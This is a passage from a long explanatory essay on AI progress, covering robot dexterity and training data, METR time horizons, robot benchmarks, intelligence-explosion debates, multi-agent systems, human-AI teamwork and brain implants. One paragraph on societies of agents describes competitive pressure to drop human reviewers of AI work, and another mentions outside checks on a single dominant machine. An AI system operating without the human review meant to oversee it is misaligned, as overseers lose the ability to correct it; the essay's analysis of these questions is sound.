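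Video is another possible source of training data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, much of it unrelated to handling objects. He doubts that software will soon recover precise finger movements from flat images. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that as its models grew, they began to transfer skills from videos of people to robots, which suggests that imprecise data can still help.

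Goldberg's preferred solution is to put robots to work and record what they do. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels, which gives the 5.5 years of data per year in the table. Waymo's robot taxis collect driving data in the same way. Both companies combine learning with conventional engineering, and people step in when a machine needs help. These fleets show that useful robots can earn the money to fund their own data collection, but recordings of parcel sorting contain little about cooking or plumbing. Goldberg expects skills to spread gradually to similar tasks, as when Ambi moved from sorting parcels to stacking them.

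### Is touch the missing ingredient?

Rodney Brooks thinks most robot developers are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argued that human dexterity depends on touch, while companies such as Tesla and Figure were trying to teach it from video alone.

In one video from a Swedish laboratory, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In a second video, her fingertips are numb, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long, although she can still feel with the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Other nerves sense how far muscles stretch and how hard they pull.

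Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers had already spent decades learning how to record and transmit them. Speech software, for example, draws on telephone research into which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. Brooks expects that it will be more than ten years before anyone profitably deploys humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity.

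The woman with numb fingers lit the match, so touch isn't strictly necessary for that task, but she had learned to use her hands while she could feel with them. Some successful robot demonstrations also need little touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that a robot can fold towels by opening and closing simple grippers, with a precision of perhaps one to three centimetres. Holson has proposed harder tests for humanoids, such as cleaning peanut butter off their own hands.

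Skilled people operating the same robots remotely can help show what the hardware allows. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such operators as a reference for 18 real-world tasks. If a person using the robot's cameras and grippers succeeds at a task where the model fails, better control software could in principle close the gap without better touch sensors.

Industry can also avoid the problem by changing the work. Brooks himself describes how companies adopted soft packaging that suction cups can grip easily. Human dexterity matters most for robots meant to do any human job in an unchanged workplace, which is the main promise of humanoids.

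### Time horizons beyond software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared AI progress in software with progress in other fields. Its measure was the time horizon, which is how long humans need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Horizons on software and reasoning tests were about 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast, so this field remained roughly two years behind.

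Tesla's driving horizon was about as long as the one for software, but it doubled only about every 20 months. If software horizons double every four months, they grow 32-fold in those 20 months.

METR calculated the driving horizon from reports of how far Tesla's cars travelled before a driver had to take over. If takeovers happen at random, once every *k* minutes on average, the chance of driving for *t* minutes without one is e^(−*t*/*k*). The horizon is the time at which this chance falls to 50%, *t* = *k* ln 2. A car that needs help once an hour therefore has a horizon of about 42 minutes. Passengers need much better odds than 50%, and this car would complete even a ten-minute trip unaided only 85% of the time.

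The data may be biased too, because drivers may use the system only where they expect it to work. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo hasn't published the figures needed to calculate its horizon. The 20-month doubling time therefore describes Tesla's cars rather than the best driving systems.

METR's evidence on robot manipulation is thinner. It used RLBench, a simulated benchmark, and took the length of each of 18 demonstrations as the time a person would need. METR had no success rates for individual tasks, so it couldn't check whether longer tasks were harder for the robots, and a time horizon means little if they aren't. METR also warned that it had too few fields with short horizons to know whether such fields catch up or stagnate.

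### What robots could do in 2026

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test with real robots. In September and October 2026, it compared five vision-language-action models with three general AI agents at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. In each of 5,699 comparisons, evaluators tested two systems on the same task without knowing which was which. The systems had not been trained for the specific task.

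The general agents did about as well as the specialised robot models, which suggests that progress in general software can carry over to robots. But matching the specialised models didn't take great skill, because none of the systems completed unfamiliar tasks reliably.

The researchers then gave each robot model 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks. On a walking humanoid, no model completed any of the five tasks there, and the models got only 13% to 23% of the way on average. A model's success on one robot was also a poor guide to its success on another, since agreement between the robots' rankings of the models was only 0.24, where 1 means identical rankings.

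Companies report better results. *π0.7* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes a model that can use kitchen appliances in places it has never seen. The figures in the table for this model and its predecessor, π0.6, come from The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) and BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can*.

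| Model | Task and conditions | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.6 | Laundry work at a commercial cleaner's | Worked without help 92% of the time | RoboHorizon |
| π0.6 | Packing products in a warehouse | 165 items an hour | RoboHorizon |
| π0.7 | Folding T-shirts with industrial arms that had no folding data of their own | 80% success | The Decoder |
| π0.7 | Using an air fryer, first instructions | 5% success | BusinessGhana |
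| π0.7 | Using an air fryer, after half an hour of rewording | 95% success | BusinessGhana |

The packing robot handled an item about every 22 seconds, which is fast enough for paid work. The laundry robot needed help for nearly five minutes of every hour. One person could therefore assist at most 12 such robots, and only if no two needed help at the same time.

With the air fryer, as when researchers asked language models about bodily experience, the model could already do much of the task but needed the right prompt. Someone at home is unlikely to spend half an hour rewording a request. Physical Intelligence cautiously describes the model's ability to combine old skills in new ways as "first signs".

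These figures don't contradict the independent test, because the companies chose the tasks and the places. The newest commercial models may also be better than those Nguyen and colleagues tested, since π0.5, one of the leaders in that test, dates from 2025. But success rates can hide problems. In simulated homes, *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) found many mistakes that standard evaluations don't usually report.

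None of this reliably shows how fast robot hands are improving. Measuring that would require testing each new generation of models on the same tasks, with the same robots and at the same sites, for several years.

### What would slow robots hold back?

AI research needs few robots because most of its experiments run on chips. Biology, medicine and materials science rely more on physical experiments, which people or machines have to carry out. Narayanan argues that AI can't quickly become superhuman at medical reasoning because it is limited by what people know about medicine. Expanding that knowledge depends partly on such experiments.

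People can do the physical work, though, and better robots would remove only some of the delay. Suppose each experiment needs six weeks for cells to grow. Robots could run a hundred experiments at once, but ten experiments that each depended on the previous result would still take more than a year.

Chip factories and power stations also depend on physical work. People have expanded both without general-purpose robots, so slow progress in robotics wouldn't stop the supply of compute from growing. That growth would still depend on skilled workers and construction times. Even with better robots, local opposition can still block new data centres.

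Robots matter much more to forecasts in which industry itself grows explosively. For that to happen, machines would have to build most of the next machines. Suppose making one robot, including its share of mines, factories and power equipment, takes *c* years of robot labour, and robots last *L* years on average. The robot workforce then grows at a yearly rate of

*g* = 1/*c* − 1/*L*.

If robots last ten years and each takes two years of labour to make, their number doubles every 1.7 years. If each takes eight years of labour, doubling takes 28 years, and if each takes ten, the robots only replace themselves.

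Even the fast case is ordinary exponential growth, and its growth rate would rise only if *c* kept falling or robots kept lasting longer. Better software could do this by improving designs and reducing mistakes, but concrete would still take time to harden. The calculation also assumes that robots do all the work and that land, energy and raw materials never run short. If a fixed number of people had to do even a tenth of the work, total output could rise at most tenfold, however many robots there were.

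Today's robots are far from meeting these conditions, and even technology that works can take decades to spread. Narayanan notes that Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and that electricity took about 40 years to replace steam power in factories.

### How far could software go without robots?

In December 2024, Erdil predicted that AI would take over programming and the abstract parts of scientific research, including AI research, before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. He thought the main obstacle to automating research was a lack of good training data, which paid experts and artificial data could probably overcome. The evidence so far fits the order he predicted. AI without a body already seems to be speeding up Anthropic's research, while robots still struggle with unfamiliar household tasks.

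Narayanan is more doubtful, mostly for reasons unrelated to robots. An AI system can play millions of games of chess and learn at once whether it won, but it can't get equally quick and accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments. If he is right, progress could slow in law, management and much of science even with excellent robots.

How long software could keep improving without new construction depends on where its efficiency gains come from. The estimates discussed earlier for gains with a fixed stock of chips range from about 9% a year to tenfold. At the low end, software would soon need more factories and power stations, and the speed of building them would limit its progress. At the high end, software could improve enormously before anyone finished building a new chip factory, and it might then help robots to catch up.

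## Does intelligence belong to single minds or to societies?

Good's argument begins with a single machine that designs a better one. Some researchers think it should begin with societies instead, because people get most of their problem-solving power from language, institutions and stored knowledge that nobody could recreate alone. They are largely right about people, but machines can form societies too, so the social view does little to show that growth will be slow or that people will remain central to it.

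### The case for a plural explosion

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who work together in a research team at Google, argue that the idea of a single mind raising itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They describe earlier leaps in intelligence as the arrival of new social units, not better brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let each generation build on what the last had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored knowledge outside people's heads. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, so the system was in effect more intelligent than he was.

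On this account, language models continue the series because they learn from the record of people communicating. Evans and colleagues infer that the next leap will come from large societies of people and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). An agent facing a hard problem could copy itself, give the copies different subtasks and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could start a group of its own.

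The history also suggests a role for individual brains. The primate research they cite links larger groups to a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, so social life and individual brains may have developed together. Other researchers dispute that link. In 2017, DeCasien, Williams and Higham compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size but group size didn't. Chimpanzees also live in groups but have no writing or law, so something about individual human brains must also matter. And a few past leaps can't show what form the next one has to take.

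### The society-of-thought experiment

Evans and Agüera y Arcas also rely on an experiment they helped to run. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked why reasoning models outperform models that answer more directly. They proposed that reasoning models simulate an argument among several people, which they called a "society of thought".

Researchers collected the written reasoning of six models on 8,262 problems. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were reasoning models. Another AI model read each text and counted four conversational habits: asking and answering questions, switching viewpoint, disagreeing, and reconciling disagreements. After allowing for length, the share of texts with questions and answers was 34.5 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built from the same base. The gap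 between QwQ-32B and its non-reasoning counterpart was 45.9 points.

The researchers tested their AI judge on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true number. So the judge can count speakers when there are several, but that doesn't show that a model's reasoning contains separate speakers, because one person arguing with herself in a diary would also sound like two people.

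To test whether the conversation helps, Kim and colleagues studied a version of DeepSeek-R1 with eight billion parameters. They found a pattern of activity linked to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and strengthened or weakened it while the model solved 1,024 number puzzles. In one puzzle, the goal is to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8% when the researchers strengthened the pattern, and fell to 23.8% when they weakened it. The small fall suggests that the model hadn't depended much on the pattern before. Strengthening a random conversational pattern raised accuracy by only about four points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one, so most of the gain came from something particular to surprise. "Oh!" may help partly by making the model go back and check its work, which it did more often,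 but the researchers estimate that checking and planning accounted for only about a fifth of the gain. They attribute the rest to a wider search for solutions.

The training experiments are more convincing. The researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, for correct answers and the right format, but never for conversation. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy on the puzzles rose from almost zero to about 58%, and its output contained more self-questioning and self-contradiction. In a further test, they trained some models on dialogues and others on monologues, with the same problems and correct answers, before giving all of them the puzzle training.

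| Model | Training step | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

Dialogue clearly helped these models learn faster, although a Qwen model without either kind of preparation eventually caught up with the dialogue version. Dialogues probably contain more mistakes and corrections than monologues, so a fairer comparison would use monologues in which one voice corrects itself just as often.

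Whether this counts as social reasoning depends on what a group contributes. Human colleagues know different things and make different mistakes, whereas the voices in a model's reasoning share one network and the same training. They can criticise a first idea but can't supply facts the network never learned. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the models simulate a group or a single mind that thinks in dialogue. However, they treat one model's use of "we" as a sign that two simulated characters recognise each other. Mathematicians who work alone also write "we", and the monologue the paper gives as an example contains the word too.

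Evans and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they write that conversation "causally accounts for" the advantage of models like DeepSeek-R1. The experiments that could show causation used models with three to eight billion parameters, mostly on number puzzles. For the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the evidence is a statistical association. The results show that a habit of self-criticism helps a model reason and that models can learn it from human conversation, but they don't rule out that a single system could keep improving.

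### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

Psychologists have tested whether groups differ in general ability, as individuals do. In 2010, Anita Woolley and her colleagues gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, varied tasks, including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which Woolley's team called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in performance (also cited in Bingley, Haslam and Wiles, *Socially-Minded Intelligence*, 2024). Groups had a higher *c* if their members were good at reading emotions and shared the talking evenly. The members' own intelligence scores predicted *c* only weakly.

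Later researchers disagree about what *c* is. Bates and Gupta tested 312 people in 2017 and found that members' IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, while equal turn-taking had no effect. In 2021, Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skills did. The pooled analysis is far larger, but it isn't independent of the original team. Results from small groups doing short tasks are also weak evidence about institutions that accumulate knowledge over centuries.

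Adding people doesn't automatically make a group more intelligent. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online with help from four strong players. Yudkowsky cites the game in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) as evidence that people pool their intelligence poorly because speech carries so little information. But Kasparov had spent decades studying other people's games, so his skill was also a product of collective knowledge.

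### Chollet on civilisation

Yudkowsky was answering *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, a 2017 essay by François Chollet. Chollet argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools, science and institutions. In his example, a gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have learned a language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He also argued that exceptionally intelligent people today don't gain exceptional control over the world.

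Chollet concluded that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that such an AI, like a person, could not build a better one by itself. He added that civilisation already improves itself, but that science progresses only linearly because bottlenecks offset the gains.

Yudkowsky replied that human brains all share nearly the same design, so we can infer little from the differences between people about a mind a hundred times larger or a million times faster. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed human players of the board game Go after three days of playing against itself. This shows that a machine can sometimes do without human knowledge, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most research lacks. His stronger point is that one machine can copy what another has learned, so machines could build up a shared culture much faster than people do.

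The two disagree less about the recent pace of science. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that progress has been linear, but he blames bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to hold back a single machine. He also objects that the world economy has grown exponentially over longer periods, despite every bottleneck.

METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, which partly fits each view. The improvement happens inside an organisation with many people, chips and shared tools, as Chollet would expect. But he also expected better artificial minds to make no qualitative difference to civilisation's progress, and AI seems to have raised the pace here, though a doubling is well short of an explosion.

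In a later interview, Chollet said that people who forecast an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a property of the brain alone, much as height is a property of a building. He thinks it emerges from a brain, a body and an environment together. Yet his definition of intelligence as efficient learning can apply to a single machine, and his ARC tests score machines one at a time. His later work is therefore compatible with a highly intelligent single machine, provided we don't assume that intelligence alone gives it power over the world.

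Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish "intelligence", an individual's mental capacity, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems, including with tools. Techne is what matters for most forecasts. As in Hutter's sped-up society, it could grow explosively without any single mind becoming much more intelligent.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding argues that if the whole economy does the work of improving machines, whether intelligence can explode depends largely on whether the economy can. He notes that economic growth has sped up greatly in the past, but recent trends in growth and computer hardware make him sceptical that it will do so again.

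### Minds or cultural technologies?

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, go further and reject the view that language models are minds. They compare models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses many facts about supply and demand into one number, so a buyer can act without knowing them. A model condenses a vast body of writing and lets people rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the paper's four authors, describes language models in a 2025 post as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval."

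On this view, making models larger won't turn them into intelligent agents, able to build a picture of a changing world, revise it and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues accept that some other kind of machine might one day do these things. GPT-6 Astra already does some of them, since its success at unfamiliar games is hard to describe as retrieval. But its developers did more than enlarge an older model, so its success doesn't refute the claim about size.

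Farrell and Shalizi restated their position in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. In their view, the singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, when markets and bureaucracies greatly increased what people could organise.

James Evans co-wrote both the 2025 paper, which denies that large models are agents, and the 2026 essay, which expects societies of agents. The two are compatible if a social technology can also act as an agent. A company, for example, is a way of organising people, but it also owns property, signs contracts and pursues plans that no single employee controls. Seeing AI as a social technology therefore helps explain where its knowledge comes from, but it doesn't set a limit on what AI can do.

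### Would a society of machines be slow?

Supporters of the plural view don't claim that it implies slow growth. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter from a book by Agüera y Arcas, describes the changes ahead as "dramatic, even exponential". Evans and colleagues imagine eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. At one trillion, that would be 125 agents per person. Yudkowsky thinks that if a system pursues its goals coherently, it matters little whether it consists of one agent or a hundred.

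Evans and his co-authors say that people will remain "in the loop", but keeping them there could slow projects down. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work and five hours of review, all done by people. If machines do the work a hundred times faster and people still review it, the project takes six hours instead of 105. If machines also do the review a hundred times faster, it takes just over one hour. A company racing its competitors would have a strong incentive to drop the human reviewers, so people would stay central only if laws, customers or the company's own caution required it.

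Experiments suggest that groups of agents sometimes do much better than one agent and sometimes much worse. In 2023, Du and colleagues had several copies of a model solve arithmetic problems, read one another's answers and revise their own. Accuracy rose from 67% for one copy to 82% after this debate. A majority vote without debate reached 75%, so about half of the gain came from making several attempts. Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that one model with a good prompt did almost as well as the best discussion systems.

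Groups also use more compute, which can make them look better than they are. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several assistants beat a single agent by 90% on the company's own test of research questions. But such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) gave single agents and groups comparable token budgets. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, groups with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the last, every type of group did worse, by 39% to 70%. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may coordinate better, but agents still can't work in parallel on steps that have to happen in order.

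Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. The table shows how often a majority vote is right if each voter is right 70% of the time.

| Number of voters | Voters make independent mistakes | Voters make identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 70% |
| 101 | Over 99.99% | 70% |

Real copies fall somewhere between the two columns. A million copies could do a huge amount of separate work, but for hard judgements a machine society would need members that differ from one another. People could provide some of that variety, and so could models with different training data, tools or experience. Farrell and colleagues themselves suggest having different models debate one another. Such a society could be plural and fast with very few people in it.

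### Who should decide what machines are for?

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that definitions of human-level AI contain political choices that experts often present as technical ones. Calling something intelligent partly describes it and partly praises it. OpenAI, for example, defines artificial general intelligence by performance on most "economically valuable work", which leaves out abilities that people value for other reasons. Most tests also examine one system working alone, as if intelligence belonged only to individuals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the public, especially people whom AI could harm, to help decide which kinds of machine intelligence are worth building.

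They are right that choosing a definition involves values, but once someone has chosen one, whether a machine meets it is a question of fact. Rejecting individualism doesn't refute forecasts of superhuman machines either. The paper itself notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for warning about superintelligence, counts companies, countries and humanity as a whole as bearers of intelligence.

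Evans and colleagues also make political proposals. Today, developers correct models mostly by training them on people's judgements of their answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and don't think it can work for billions of agents. They would rely more on institutions with fixed roles. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge or a jury does, whoever fills the role. Similarly, a labour department's AI could check a company's hiring software for discrimination.

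These may be good proposals, but they don't depend on the claim that intelligence is social. Someone who expected a single dominant machine would have even more reason to want outside checks on it. Evans and his co-authors also complain that fear of a single mind leads to policies against a technology that may never exist, but a policy's drawbacks don't show whether the forecast behind it is true.

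The social origin of machine knowledge also doesn't determine who should control or profit from it. Farrell and colleagues warn that the owners of large models could keep most of the gains from what other people wrote. Calling that unfair, as many readers will, requires a moral principle about what contributors deserve. A surgeon's skill also rests on centuries of other people's discoveries, and societies have made very different rules about who pays for that skill and who benefits from it.

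A society can also become more capable without serving its members. Bingley and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to be first author on highly cited papers. She might do better in a fragmented laboratory than in a more effective one that shares first authorship evenly. Likewise, a society of people and machines could solve more problems every year while most people had less say in which ones.

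## How closely can people be joined to machines?

People could join with AI in three ways: by working alongside it, through electrodes in the brain, or, in principle, by copying their brains into software. People usually do better work with AI than without it, but the AI alone would often have done better still. Implants let some paralysed people move a cursor about as fast as other people do with a mouse, but no implant has given anyone a faster connection to a machine than healthy hands and voices do. Scientists have mapped the wiring of a fly's brain but are far from being able to copy a human one.

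### Working alongside AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2017 that people had already started merging with machines, pointing to phones, social media and search engines (*Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink*, Observer, 2026). If ordinary use counts as merging, researchers can test it by checking whether a person and an AI do better together than either does alone.

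*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, most of which used AI from before the chatbot era. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two working alone. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes, adding AI raised performance by 0.46 when people were stronger than the AI, while adding people lowered it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

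The same researchers repeated the exercise with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

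A simple example shows how both results can be true. Suppose an AI answers 90% of questions correctly and a person 70%, and the person overrules the AI on a random fifth of the questions. Together they get 86% right, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the person would have to overrule it mainly when it was wrong.

The shortfall may be smaller than it looks. Choosing the better performer after seeing the results favours whichever side got lucky, and the gap shrank to 0.20 when the researchers removed outlying experiments. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed work, so most of the models were probably well behind those of late 2026. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the researchers warn that this comparison doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

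### From brain signals to words

A brain implant for communication picks up the small electrical pulses neurons produce when they fire. Neuralink, the company Elon Musk co-founded, makes one called the N1. According to MeteoWeb's *Neuralink ottiene il via libera della FDA per lo studio clinico decisivo* (2026), the N1 has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads thinner than a hair, which a surgical robot inserts into the motor cortex, the area that controls voluntary movement.

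The implant sends its signals to a computer, where software called a decoder works out what the person is trying to do. For a cursor, the simplest decoder is a weighted sum:

*v* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *b*,

where *v* is the cursor's speed in one direction, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the firing rates at each electrode, and *b* is a constant. To calibrate it, the person tries to make known movements while the software adjusts the weights until the sums match. A second set of weights controls the other direction.

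Typing works similarly, except that the decoder estimates the probability of each letter. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a trial in which participants attempted finger movements as if using a keyboard. Smithsonian magazine explains that each of 30 movements stood for a different key. A language model then corrected unlikely sequences of letters. Speech decoders do the same with the sounds of words that a person tries to say.

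The table shows how fast these systems are. In the last column, each word counts as five characters and each character as one bit, following a method explained below.

| System | Words a minute | Wrong words | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown typing implant, faster participant, 2026 | 22 | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing, best participants, 2026 | 40 | Not reported | 3.3 |
| Speech implant, University of California, Davis, 2025 | 56 | Under 1% in tests | 4.7 |
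| Speech implant, Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 24% | 5.2 |
| Speech implant, University of California, San Francisco, 2023 | 78 | About 25% | 6.5 |
| Skilled typist | 120 | – | 10 |
| Person giving a talk | 160 | – | 13 |

The Davis result is arguably the most impressive, because a man with the paralysing disease ALS used the implant at home for almost two years. The faster systems got about one word in four wrong. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink hopes to reach 140 words a minute in its speech trial, which would be close to the speed of normal conversation.

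Cursor control has improved more. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to select random squares on a grid:

bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds,

where *N* is the number of squares. One correct selection a second on a grid of 900 squares gives 9.8 bits a second. In 2017, three people in a Stanford study reached between 1.4 and 3.7, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) relays the company's claim that several of its participants have reached 8 to 10 bits a second, the usual range for a healthy person with a mouse, and that one has exceeded it.

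Few people have these implants. Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk* reported that Musk planned "high-volume production" in 2026, but Neuralink's total rose only from 21 participants in January to just over 30 in November. On 25 November the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a "pivotal" trial in people with ALS, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). The implant is still experimental, and companies use such trials to apply for permission to sell a device.

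Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, wants to avoid putting implants into brain tissue. It launched in January 2026 with $252 million and plans to use ultrasound and specially designed molecules, but it thinks about the project "in decades rather than years". *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), published by another company, Aleph, shows the blood vessels in a living brain, imaged through the skull. Aleph hopes to infer brain activity from blood flow, but blood flow lags behind neural activity by seconds, so this approach seems better suited to detecting what someone is looking at than to fast typing.

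### Do people think at ten bits a second?

Musk has said that Neuralink's long-term purpose is to let people live in symbiosis with AI, because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that all human behaviour, not just finger movement, runs at about ten bits a second. They argue that a telephone would therefore serve Musk as well as a brain implant.

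A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so ten bits pick out one option from about 1,000. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. The calculation leaves out differences that don't affect the task, such as how hard the typist hits a key. It also counts each character as only about one bit, because English is very predictable.

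| Activity | What the researchers counted | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
| Fast typing | Ten characters a second, one bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | One of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | One of about 2²²⁶ orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Speaking, average of 17 languages | Syllables a second and how predictable they are | 39 |

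Ten bits a second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, as the last row shows. Zheng and Meister also list 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Part of the spread comes from how researchers measure predictability. The speech estimate is based on predicting each syllable only from the one before it, which makes language look less predictable, and so richer in information, than it is to a listener who has followed the whole conversation.

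Another objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told the New York Times that counting the unconscious signals for standing and walking would give a far higher rate (Zimmer 2024). Paradromics, a company that makes implants, calculates that posture alone takes about 465 bits a second, from 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, updated ten times a second. That figure is too high because it treats every joint as free to jump to any position regardless of the others. Counting the keys on a keyboard without allowing for the predictability of English leads to the same kind of error. Even so, the true figure could be well above ten bits a second, which matters for anyone who wants to control a robot body. It matters less for sharing ideas with an AI, and Sauerbrei accepts the low estimate for conscious tasks.

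It's also possible that people think much faster than they can act. The Rubik's cube result counts against this, since inspecting the cube takes little movement but is no faster than typing. Still, every measurement depends on some form of behaviour, so in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) treats the speed of inner thought as an open question, but doubts that better implants would let people communicate much faster. An implant might detect a word that a person has considered and rejected, or an emotion she would rather hide. Neither counts as something she has said until she chooses to express it, which takes time.

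Better implants could settle the argument. Zheng and Meister are right if users stay near ten bits a second after years of practice, and wrong if users reach several hundred. In 2024, Musk predicted that implants would beat existing records by orders of magnitude. Paradromics claims that its device can carry more than 200 bits a second, but that is the hardware's capacity, not a rate at which anyone has communicated with it. So far, the fastest users have controlled a cursor roughly as well as people do with a mouse, as Zheng and Meister would expect.

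The number of electrodes seems to matter less than one might think. After most of the threads in Neuralink's first patient came loose, only about 10% to 15% of his implant worked, yet Musk claimed that the patient had doubled the world record.

### Writing information into the brain

Devices that send signals into the nervous system have worked best for the senses. Surgeons have fitted more than a million cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve and let many deaf people follow speech. Artificial vision has been harder. Zheng and Meister describe the early retinal implants as a failure that left every patient legally blind. In a 2025 trial of a newer implant, PRIMA, 26 of the 32 patients with macular degeneration who were tested after a year could see noticeably more detail. In January, Neuralink was waiting for approval to test its planned vision implant, Blindsight, according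 to LatestLY's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*. Musk expects its first images to be coarse.

A 2018 experiment by Hampson and colleagues is the closest anyone has come to writing a memory. Their subjects were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for memory. The researchers recorded the activity that accompanied successful recall in each patient, then stimulated the same area with a matching pattern. Scores on memory tests rose by about a third. The stimulation strengthened memories the patients were already forming, but gave them no knowledge they hadn't acquired themselves.

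Jiang argues that nobody will be able to upload physical skills like files. A pianist's brain activity fits her own hands, muscles and years of practice, so the same pattern would send the wrong commands to someone else's fingers. Stimulation might help a learner improve faster, but the learner would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could deliver purely factual knowledge.

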